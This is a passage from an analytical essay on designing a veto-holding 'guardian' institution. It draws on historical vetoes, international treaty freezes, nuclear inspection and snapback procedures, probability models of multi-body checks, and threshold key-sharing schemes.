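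Keeping a strong office alive appears to be harder. Rose gives each office one point for each of 21 features, such as a type of power or access to a branch of government. The Hungarian ombudsman, which scored 19, and the Israeli commissioner, which scored 15, no longer exist. The Hungarian deputy, with 13, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, with 12, still do. France's council for future generations scored 6 and lasted only from 1993 to 1995. Its president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests. Rose concludes that offices of medium strength, partly independent of politicians, have the best chance of surviving.

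This is plausible, but eight cases are too few to establish it. The scoring gives a power to advise the same weight as a power to suspend a law. Malta's guardian scored the same as Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, and only the Maltese one survives. Rose also reports that the surviving offices were 15 years old on average in 2023, while the abolished ones had lasted 5.5 years. Canada's office, founded in 1996, accounts for much of that difference. The other three survivors were about seven to eleven years old, roughly the age of the British commission when the government abolished it.

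### Growth, paralysis, capture and abolition

These offices failed in four ways, which the differences between them help to explain. The tribunate grew into a general power to govern. In Poland the veto paralysed the Sejm, and foreign governments gained control of the veto by influencing the people who could use it. Politicians abolished the Israeli office and reduced the Hungarian one.

| Office | Who could use the veto | What one veto stopped | What it cost the user | How others could get past it |
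|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman tribunes | Any one of ten | One act, bill or election | Little, while inviolability held | Another tribune's veto; after 133 BC, removal by the assembly |
| Polish deputies before 1652 | Any deputy, in principle | Usually one bill | Pressure from the king and colleagues | Persuasion, or passing the measure anyway |
| Polish deputies after 1652 | Any deputy | The whole session | Little, and sometimes a reward | A confederation |
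| Israeli commissioner | One person | A bill, for a time | The goodwill of the parliament that set the budget | Waiting, or leaving the post empty |
| Hungarian ombudsman | One person | A decision, for a time | Conflict with the government | A new constitution |

The table cannot show which difference mattered most. Poland after 1652 had a broader veto than before, but it also had new kings, long wars and stronger neighbours. These offices are well known partly because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often a power to block goes wrong. Vetoes that fall out of use attract less attention. For example, no British monarch has refused a bill since 1708, though nobody has repealed the power.

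How often a veto is used also depends on the holder's character and the political situation. Poland's president today can veto a bill, though three-fifths of the voting deputies in the Sejm can override him. The blogger boergenjaa, in *When Democracy Says No*, counts 4 vetoes by Bronisław Komorowski, who served one five-year term, and 37 by Karol Nawrocki in less than a year. Both men had the same constitutional power. The counts come from a single blogger, but some miscounting would not close so wide a gap.

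#### What a guardian could copy or avoid

The tribunes' growth fits Nunnari's result that a veto holder who can also make proposals keeps gaining. Their power to call an assembly was as important as the veto, because it let them make proposals there. Other people would therefore need to appoint a guardian's members and organise any vote about its future. The case of Licinius and Sextius, who blocked elections they did not object to in order to get a land law and a consulship, suggests also limiting the grounds for a veto. A guardian that could veto a launch only because of what the launch itself would do could not lawfully use its veto as they did.

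Narrow vetoes also reduce the risk of paralysis. If a guardian rejects one probe design, the company's other projects should go ahead, as the other bills did in 1611. A rule that rejecting one part of a plan rejects all of it would make each veto more like Siciński's. But keeping vetoes narrow conflicts with the need to consider connected projects together, so the mandate would have to let the guardian review them jointly without letting it block the harmless ones.

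The risk of capture depends heavily on how many people can act alone. Suppose a chamber has 180 deputies, about as many as the Sejm, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to break up a session for money. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84

If a veto instead needs five of nine key holders, each with the same 1 per cent chance of being for sale, the probability that five can be bought is about one in 80 million. The real risk would be much higher, because people who share a patron or a government are likely to give way together, as Polish deputies did. Sharing the keys therefore protects a guardian only if the holders depend on different people. In Rome, senators could also use one friendly tribune to stop the other nine from acting.

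All of these problems get worse when a veto has few consequences for the person who uses it. Polish deputies could end a session and be thanked by a patron when they got home. A guardian's members could be required to sign each veto and defend it in public. But if vetoing put their careers at too much risk, they might let a dangerous project through. The Israeli commissioner had some reason for such caution, because his budget came from the parliament he could delay.

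Such an office is hard to protect from abolition without creating a guardian nobody can remove. Hungary's ombudsman was part of the constitutional order, but a large majority still downgraded the office. Poland's cardinal laws protected the veto more strongly, which delayed reform until the country had little time to benefit from it. Letting a legislature override single vetoes might give it less reason to attack the office itself, though the Knesset could already get past its commissioner by waiting and still chose not to appoint another.

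## Treaties that froze claims and actions

Governments have sometimes agreed to postpone a final step while a question was unresolved, without creating an authority that could block a breach. They have done this for Antarctica, the deep seabed, the Moon, whales and the climate, with very different results.

### Antarctica

In the 1940s and 1950s, Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping parts of the Antarctic Peninsula. International law gives weight to what a state does on the land it claims, so each country built bases and opened post offices to strengthen its case. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British landing party.

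The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 stopped this contest without settling the claims. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists seven signatories with claims: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", and other countries recognise no claims.

Under the first paragraph of Article IV of the *Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961), a state that signs does not give up its claim, weaken its basis for a future claim, or change its position on any other state's claim. The second paragraph provides that, while the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can support or undermine a claim or create rights of sovereignty, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

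The second paragraph of Article IV removes the reason to race to build bases. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to a government, and a new base would raise its chance of eventually winning the territory by 20 percentage points. The base is then worth 20, so a government that can build it for 5 will do so, and its rivals will follow. Under Article IV, the base adds nothing to the claim unless the treaty collapses and the old rules return. If the government puts the chance of that at 10 per cent, the base is worth only 2. The base would be worth building for this purpose only if the government put the chance above 25 per cent.

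Article IV also protects governments that do nothing. A state that stays silent while a rival occupies disputed land normally risks appearing to accept the occupation. In Antarctica it loses no rights by waiting, so it does not have to respond each time a rival builds a hut or raises a flag.

Countries still compete to some extent in Antarctica, because a base would remain useful if the Antarctic Treaty ended. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. Research stations also help a country qualify as a consultative party, one of the states that make decisions under the treaty.

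The freeze has no end date. The parties can change the treaty by unanimous agreement, and since 1991 any consultative party has been able to call a review conference, but none has. The parties inspect one another's stations, which are all ["open at all times to inspection"]. Nobody has made an internationally recognised new claim since 1961. The claimants have not settled the old ones either, because the treaty gives them no deadline or procedure for doing so.

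#### The mining ban

Mining threatened to reopen the dispute, because a government that licenses a mine acts as if it owns the land. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, the parties finished an agreement that would have allowed mining under strict controls. It could not enter into force without every claimant. Tracey describes in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* how Australia, joined by France, abandoned the agreement and pressed for a ban.

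The result was the Madrid Protocol of 1991, in force since 1998. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* confirms that the ban has no time limit, although many people believe it expires in 2048. The procedure for amending it changes that year.

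Until 2048, changes need the agreement of every consultative party, according to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*. From 2048, any of them can request a review conference. *Introducing the Protocol*, by the environmental coalition ASOC, describes the steps that would follow. A majority would have to adopt the change, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify it, including all 26 from the 1991 group. Any one of those 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by not ratifying. The parties would also need binding rules for mining before anyone could start.

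ASOC thinks this makes a change in 2048 very unlikely. However, if a conference adopts an amendment to the ban that has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. Twenty of the original 26 would have to support the amendment first, so no state could open this route alone.

The mining ban has held so far, although complying with it has not required anyone to give up a profitable Antarctic mine. Its weak point is the exception for research. A Russian state company has surveyed the seabed off Antarctica and publicised its oil and gas potential, while Russia maintains that the work is scientific. The same survey can serve both science and prospecting, and inspectors cannot tell which one a government intends.

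### The deep seabed

Parts of the ocean floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. By the late 1960s, companies hoped to mine them in waters that belonged to no country. On 15 December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that, until an international regime existed, states and persons were ["bound to refrain"] from exploiting the resources of this area. It added that no claim to the area or its resources would be recognised, a provision similar to Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty.

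The resolution had much less force than a treaty because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The UN's record of *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) gives the vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. Most of the industrial countries that might have mined the seabed voted against it. The resolution also did not provide for inspectors or set a date for the regime that would end the pause.

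Companies kept preparing to mine the seabed. In 1974 the American firm Deepsea Ventures claimed exclusive rights to a large area of the Pacific floor, but the US State Department declined to recognise them. In 1978 a consortium lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules in a test. Two years later Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the government license American companies while treaty negotiations continued. Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and the Soviet Union soon passed similar laws. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the American government issued four exploration licences in 1984, two of which Lockheed Martin still holds.

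No commercial mine has ever opened on the international seabed, but this does not show that the moratorium worked. Metal prices fell in the 1980s and the technology was expensive, so even the companies that ignored the resolution did not mine.

#### The international regime

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994, created the regime that the General Assembly had called for. It declares the international seabed the common heritage of humankind and forbids members to recognise any claim to it or its minerals outside the treaty's rules. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there. It has approved 32 exploration contracts but has not finished the rules for commercial extraction.

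The delay in completing the mining rules works as a second, unplanned freeze. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that the number of countries calling for a moratorium or precautionary pause reached 46 at the International Seabed Authority's July meetings, while others wanted the rules completed so that mining could begin. Many contractors were spending less on exploration than they had planned and blamed the missing rules.

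Under a 1994 agreement, a state that sponsors a miner can require the Authority to finish the rules within two years. Nauru did so in 2021. The Authority missed the 2023 deadline, but nobody had applied to mine by then. Unlike Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, this regime favors early arrivals, because an exploration contract gives its holder the exclusive right to explore an area and priority if it later applies to mine there.

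#### The dispute in late 2026

The United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining under the 1980 Act. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which issues the permits, let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and that the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It asked to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000, and part of that area overlaps with contracts that the Authority gave to the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

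Other firms followed. Alberts and Alegría calculate that, in the main nodule zone of the Pacific, American claims and applications now cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts. Some of the American areas overlap with the Authority's and some with each other, the kind of scramble the 1969 resolution was supposed to prevent.

No one has an American permit to mine yet. In September the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a lawsuit over the agency's decision to certify an exploration application from the company, a step that comes before any licence. The company expects a decision on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). PJ Media's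 *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a commentary in favour of the project, says this decision also concerns only certification and would be followed by an environmental study.

The American government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. In July the Authority's members discussed asking an international tribunal whether the ban on appropriating the seabed binds countries outside the treaty, and how far members must go in refusing to recognise rights in the minerals. They failed to agree on a request and postponed the matter to 2027.

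The answer to the second part could affect the company directly, because it has been looking at processing plants overseas as well as in the United States. If members refused to treat the nodules as its property, it might be unable to process or sell them in most of the world. But an American mine that supplied American factories would avoid most of this pressure.

### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 froze claims before anyone had reached the Moon. Article II bars nations from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty has no expiry date, and a party can leave on a year's notice. It has no inspectorate, though parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon on a reciprocal basis.

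The ban on claiming territory has held well. The United States planted flags on the Moon but never claimed it. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground, but other states did not accept the claims.

Governments disagree about whether a company that digs up lunar ice has appropriated part of the Moon. Some say it has not, just as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. Others reply that a treaty against appropriation "by means of use" cannot allow people to remove the Moon piece by piece.

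The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of humankind and commits its parties to set up an international regime to govern extraction once it is about to become feasible. The agreement has had only 17 parties since Saudi Arabia withdrew, and they do not include the United States, Russia or China.

Countries that want to extract space resources have instead acted on their own reading of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed a set of principles called the Artemis Accords, which dozens of countries have since joined. The accords state that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. Also in 2020, NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies,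 one of them for a dollar, partly to set a precedent. A UN working group is due to recommend principles in 2027.

A precedent of this kind could matter because Article II forbids claims but, unlike Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, does not deprive acts of legal weight while the question is open. States interpret treaties partly by looking at what the parties have done under them, so early extraction can strengthen the case that extraction is lawful. Extracting early also brings a practical advantage, because the Accords provide for "safety zones" in which others should avoid harmful interference. The first company at a good deposit of ice near the Moon's south pole could keep it for years without claiming the ground.

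### Whaling

The whaling moratorium is the only one of these freezes that stopped an established industry. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) puts the 20th-century commercial catch at nearly 3 million whales. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The commission was to reassess whale stocks and consider new limits by 1990.

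The deadline passed and the zero limits stayed, since changing them takes a three-quarters majority. The Commission's scientists devised a way to calculate safe catches, and the Commission accepted it in 1994, but members never used it. The pause had begun as a way to learn about whale numbers, but it continued because many governments by then opposed killing whales at all, and better data could not resolve that disagreement about values.

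The Commission's founding treaty lets a government exempt itself from a decision by objecting within a set period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and they were among the countries with the most to lose.

- Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.
- Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It went on killing whales under permits for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. It left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.
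- Iceland left in 1992, returned ten years later with a reservation to the ban, and resumed in 2006.

*IWC70 Hobart 2026* (2026), an article by Jennifer D. on a small French site, reports that more than 45,000 whales have been killed since 1986. If that is about right, the average is around 1,100 a year, compared with about 30,000 a year over the 20th century. The moratorium probably caused only part of this decline, because many stocks had already collapsed and demand also fell. WAMC reports that Japan ate about 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and eats about 5,000 now.

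The freeze on commercial whaling may be getting stronger. The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that Iceland's government plans to propose a permanent ban in February 2027. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda to reopen the way to commercial whaling was dropped on the last day of the Commission's 2026 meeting.

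Whaling also shows that a limit can fail badly when nobody checks compliance. Before the moratorium, the Commission relied on each country to report its own catch. Soviet fleets reported killing about 2,700 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere between the late 1940s and early 1970s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian scientists revealed that the true number was more than 48,000.

### Geoengineering

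In a 2010 decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. Geoengineering means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for instance by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The decision exempts small research studies in a controlled setting.

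This decision has little legal force, though campaigners often call it a moratorium. The text only "invites" governments to consider the guidance, and a conference decision does not bind the parties as the Convention itself does. The United States has never ratified the Convention. The decision names nobody to check compliance or to judge when the science is adequate, so the pause has no end date and no clear way to end.

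Nobody has carried out geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate, but smaller projects have gone ahead anyway. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada poured about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific to feed plankton, hoping to increase salmon numbers and sell carbon credits. The public learned of it months later. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico and sold "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban only after the news came out.

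Large-scale geoengineering would be hard to hide, but the decision does not remove the benefit of going first. A country suffering from extreme heat that used geoengineering would get the cooling whether or not anyone recognised its right to it.

### Why some freezes held

| Freeze | Was the act profitable at the time? | Would others notice a breach? | Did the freeze cancel the gain from moving first? | Result so far |
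|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic claims | No, but states competed for territory | Yes, a claim has to be public | Yes, while the treaty lasts | Held |
| Antarctic mining | No | Mining yes, prospecting less easily | Mostly, since nobody can get a lawful title | Held |
| Seabed, 1969 resolution | Not yet, though companies expected it to be | Yes for mining | No, because the likely miners rejected it | Ignored, but no commercial mining |
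| Seabed, 1982 Convention | Not yet | Yes for mining | Among members only, and contractors get priority | Under strain |
| Claims in space | No | Yes | Yes for territory, no for good sites and resources | Held for territory, disputed for resources |
| Whaling | Yes for some fleets, though declining | Poorly before independent observers | No, whalers kept what they caught | Far fewer catches, three countries outside |
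| Geoengineering | Barely | Large projects yes, small ones often not | No | Small breaches, no large ones |

Most of the freezes that held covered acts that nobody could profit from at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the agreements achieved. States may have signed them only when they had little to lose. The freeze on Antarctic claims is the best evidence that such agreements can restrain states that have something to gain. Governments had already sent ships and fired warning shots in disputes over the territory, and they largely stopped competing once their bases could no longer strengthen their claims.

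The three points can be combined in one rough condition. Someone has a reason to break a freeze if

s × R + K > c + d × F

Here R is the gain that depends on other people's recognition, such as title to land, and s is the chance that the freeze will collapse and the act will count after all. K is the gain that the actor keeps with or without that recognition. c is the cost of the act, d is the chance that others detect it, and F is the penalty if they do.

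Denying legal effect reduces only the first term. In the Antarctic example, R is 20, s is 0.1, K is 0 and c is 5, so the base is not worth building even without a penalty. For a whaler with the same possible gain, all 20 units are in K, because the meat can be eaten or sold at home. Whaling stays profitable unless the expected penalty is above 15. If a breach has a 90 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of 17 is enough. If the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty has to be above 150, and few treaties contain a penalty close to that size.

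A promise is therefore not enough to freeze an activity that is already profitable. Those who profit will object, leave the agreement, or look for an exception, as the whaling countries did. American pressure over fishing rights changed Japan's behaviour more than the Commission's vote did, and Japan still found a way to continue whaling. Governments could pay an industry to stop or close the markets it sells to, but a guardian with only a veto could do neither. A freeze is much easier to agree on before the industry exists.

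When an act is easy to hide, drafters can sometimes freeze a later, more visible step instead. A government can hide the design of a self-copying probe more easily than its launch, and a claim to a star system is useless unless it is public. But this does not help with an act that brings its benefit before anyone else knows about it, such as developing a weapon in secret.

States could also use Article IV's technique to reduce a guardian's work. If they agreed that reaching a star system during the reflection period would create no rights to it, anyone who wanted legal title would lose the reason to hurry, and the guardian would not have to block every expedition. The agreement would not deter settlers who expected to be too far away and too well defended for anyone ever to remove them. They would not need legal recognition, so someone would still have to stop them from launching.

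## Dividing the power: inspection regimes and shared keys

The minimal guardian has separate bodies to detect, judge and enforce, and several holders share its keys. International weapons inspection has tested the separation of functions, and some computer systems have tested shared keys.

### From inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure in the agency's statute. Inspectors must report any breach to the Director General, who must report it to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it must inform the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

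The Board chooses when to make a finding, so this is not automatic, despite the word "shall". In 2004 South Korea admitted to secret experiments with uranium and plutonium, and the Board expressed serious concern without finding non-compliance. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the history of the system.

Iran's case shows how long each step can take. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at sites Iran had not declared as nuclear. Between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. It did not find Iran in breach until 12 June 2025, when it adopted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board relied on the Director General's conclusion that Iran had hidden nuclear material and activities at three locations. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had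 used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden.

The same resolution postponed the report to the Security Council because its sponsors wanted to give Iran more time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and the agency stopped its inspections. The Board did not vote to report Iran until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Council is unlikely to act because both can veto any measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

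Separating the functions did some good. The inspectors could publish their findings even though two permanent members of the Council opposed punishing Iran, and the Board could reach a verdict because nobody has a veto there. But the statute sets no deadline for the Board, so each step gave governments another chance to wait. A guardian's mandate would need a time limit for each body and a rule for what happens when a body misses it.

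The inspectors also depend on the country they inspect for access. Since the attacks, Iran has let them into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. Its ambassador says the damage makes safe access impossible. Before the war Iran had more than 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the agency cannot verify what has happened to it. A guardian's detecting body would therefore need some way to watch from outside.

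### The test-ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on remote monitoring. Its stations pick up vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and test the air for radioactive particles. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which locates and analyses unusual events. The member states receive both the raw data and the analysis, and they, not the treaty's organisation, judge whether a country has tested a bomb.

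CTBTO (2026) describes a training programme to enable every signatory to analyse the data itself. Without this training, governments that lack their own experts would have to trust someone else's interpretation.

An incident in August 1997 shows the benefit of letting many people check the evidence. American officials suspected that Russia had tested a bomb on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists in several countries examined the recordings and placed the event under the Kara Sea, far from the test site. The American government later dropped the suspicion. A single body that had issued a verdict in the first week would have been under pressure to defend it.

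A hostile government can block very little under this arrangement, because the organisation publishes measurements and never votes on guilt. But a detection doesn't automatically trigger a response. The treaty provides for on-site inspections if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but it has not entered into force. In the meantime, a preparatory commission of the treaty's 187 signatories provisionally runs the stations and the data centre (CTBTO, 2025), which have worked for decades without the executive council.

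A guardian could publish its detectors' data in the same way, so that outsiders could notice if the judges ignored a dangerous project or exaggerated the danger of a harmless one. It could not publish everything, because the data might reveal how to build what it was trying to stop.

### Snapback

The Security Council's usual rules favour inaction. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In 2015 the Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal that limited the country's nuclear programme. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto the return of the sanctions. The drafters of resolution 2231 avoided this by reversing the question that the Council would vote on. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, explain the procedure,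 known as snapback:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another participant is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

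A veto could then only restore the sanctions. Suppose each permanent member independently has an even chance of wanting sanctions. Under the usual rules, all five must at least tolerate them, which has a probability of (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Under snapback, any one member is enough, so the probability is about 97 per cent.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It fell short of the nine votes needed to pass, so no veto was necessary. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's timetable by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, three weeks before the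 power to restore them would have expired.

Russia rejected the result. Its representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no valid grounds to use the procedure and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The United States had met a similar objection in August 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. In both cases, reversing the default shifted the argument from whether to restore sanctions to who was entitled to restore them.

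Enforcement has also stalled. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, and Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that it did not meet in the year after the sanctions returned. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) adds that the committee has no chair and that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed a resolution to renew the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The drafters had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but Russia and China could still block the appointment of people to monitor them.

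The sanctions also made detection harder. Iran had agreed with the IAEA on 9 September 2025 to resume inspections, but the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran decided to suspend the agreement after the sanctions returned.

A guardian could attach a snapback to its approvals. Suppose it lets a company send out a probe because the company can recall it. If any member of the detecting body reported that the recall signal had failed, the permission would end after 30 days unless the judges voted to continue it. The mandate would have to guarantee the investigators' appointments and budget in the same way, or opponents could do to them what Russia and China did to the expert panel.

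### One check or two

Letting any one participant raise the alarm catches more breaches but produces more false alarms. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in a 1986 paper on how organisations choose projects. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs two people's approval, with what they called a polyarchy, in which either one's approval is enough.

Their arithmetic applies equally to vetoes. Suppose two bodies assess a proposal independently. Each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising an irreversible act and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. If a veto requires both, the chances of stopping an irreversible act and a harmless one are

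0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If either body can issue a veto, the chances are

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The better rule depends on how common irreversible acts are and how bad each mistake is. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, ten of them irreversible.

| Rule | Irreversible acts stopped, out of 10 | Harmless acts stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 9 | 99 |
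| Both must agree | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Either is enough | 9.9 | 188 |
| Either can pause, and a third body must confirm | 8.9 | 19 |

If failing to block a single irreversible act would be catastrophic, 188 unnecessary vetoes may be acceptable. But a guardian that was wrong in 95 per cent of its vetoes would probably soon lose public support.

The last row combines the two rules. Either of the first two bodies can order a short pause, and a third, equally accurate and independent body decides whether to make it a lasting veto. This blocks about a tenth as many harmless acts as letting either body veto alone, though 188 companies still have to wait for a ruling. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence. Technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause,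 while a board of experts would have to approve major steps such as training a new model. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be evaluating their own work.

All these figures assume that the bodies make unrelated mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the chance that both flag a proposal becomes

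0.81 + 0.09ρ for an irreversible act, and 0.01 + 0.09ρ for a harmless one

If the two bodies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to agree stops 5.5 per cent of harmless acts (54 of the 990) instead of 1 per cent. Letting either one veto catches 94.5 per cent of irreversible acts instead of 99 per cent. At a correlation of 1, the second body adds nothing, and both rules catch 90 per cent of irreversible acts and stop 10 per cent of harmless ones. Two panels that read the same company's test results, or hire from the same small group of experts, could easily make errors this closely correlated. A second body helps much more if it relies on separate measurements.

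### Splitting a key

A threshold key divides a single function among many people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that a group with too few shares learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line

y = 5 + 3x

The three holders receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Together, the first two can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. But the first holder alone knows only that the height at x = 1 is 8, and a line through that point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few shares. Requiring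 more shares takes a curve with higher powers of x, up to x⁸ when nine of 12 shares are needed.

Shamir's method has a weakness when used for a guardian's key, because once enough people combine their shares, the computer that combines them holds the whole key and could use it again. Many newer systems avoid this by never assembling a key. Each person signs with their own key, and a program checks that there are enough signatures.

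#### Capture and paralysis

Suppose that using the guardian's power takes nine of 12 key holders, and that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of bribing, deceiving or threatening each of them, independently of the rest. The attacker gains control only with at least nine of them. The probability is

Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ for k = 9 to 12 ≈ 0.00000017

or about 1.7 in 10 million. Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 12.

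Holders may also be ill, unreachable or dead. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being absent, four or more will be missing about 2.6 per cent of the time, leaving too few to act. Requiring more keys makes capture less likely but increases this risk of paralysis.

| Keys needed, out of 12 | Chance of capture | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.0003% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 0.00002% | 2.6% |
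| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 72% |

Four corrupt holders out of 12 can also paralyse a system that needs nine keys by withholding theirs. If blocking a launch took nine keys, they could let it through.

The risk of capture is much higher if holders depend on the same people, as many Polish deputies did. Suppose the 12 come from four countries, three from each, and each government has a 10 per cent chance of forcing its citizens to cooperate with the attacker. Three governments could then supply nine keys, and the chance of capture rises to 0.37 per cent, more than 20,000 times higher. If nine of the holders came from one country, the chance would be at least 10 per cent. Nine keys also work equally well whether their holders have judged a case honestly or made a private deal.

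Thieves have exploited both kinds of dependence. Ronin, a network built for an online game, required five of nine keys to release its customers' money. The company behind the game held four, and the holder of a fifth had once let the company sign on its behalf and never cancelled the permission. In March 2022 hackers who had broken into the company used all five keys to take about $600 million, and nobody noticed for six days. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the software that its signers all used. Holding separate keys gave little protection because the signers' screens showed a routine transfer, and they thought they were approving it.

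### The internet's master key

The best-documented shared key protects the internet's directory, which converts names into the numerical addresses computers use. This master key lets computers verify that nobody has forged the directory's top level. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has used the key in public ceremonies since 2010.

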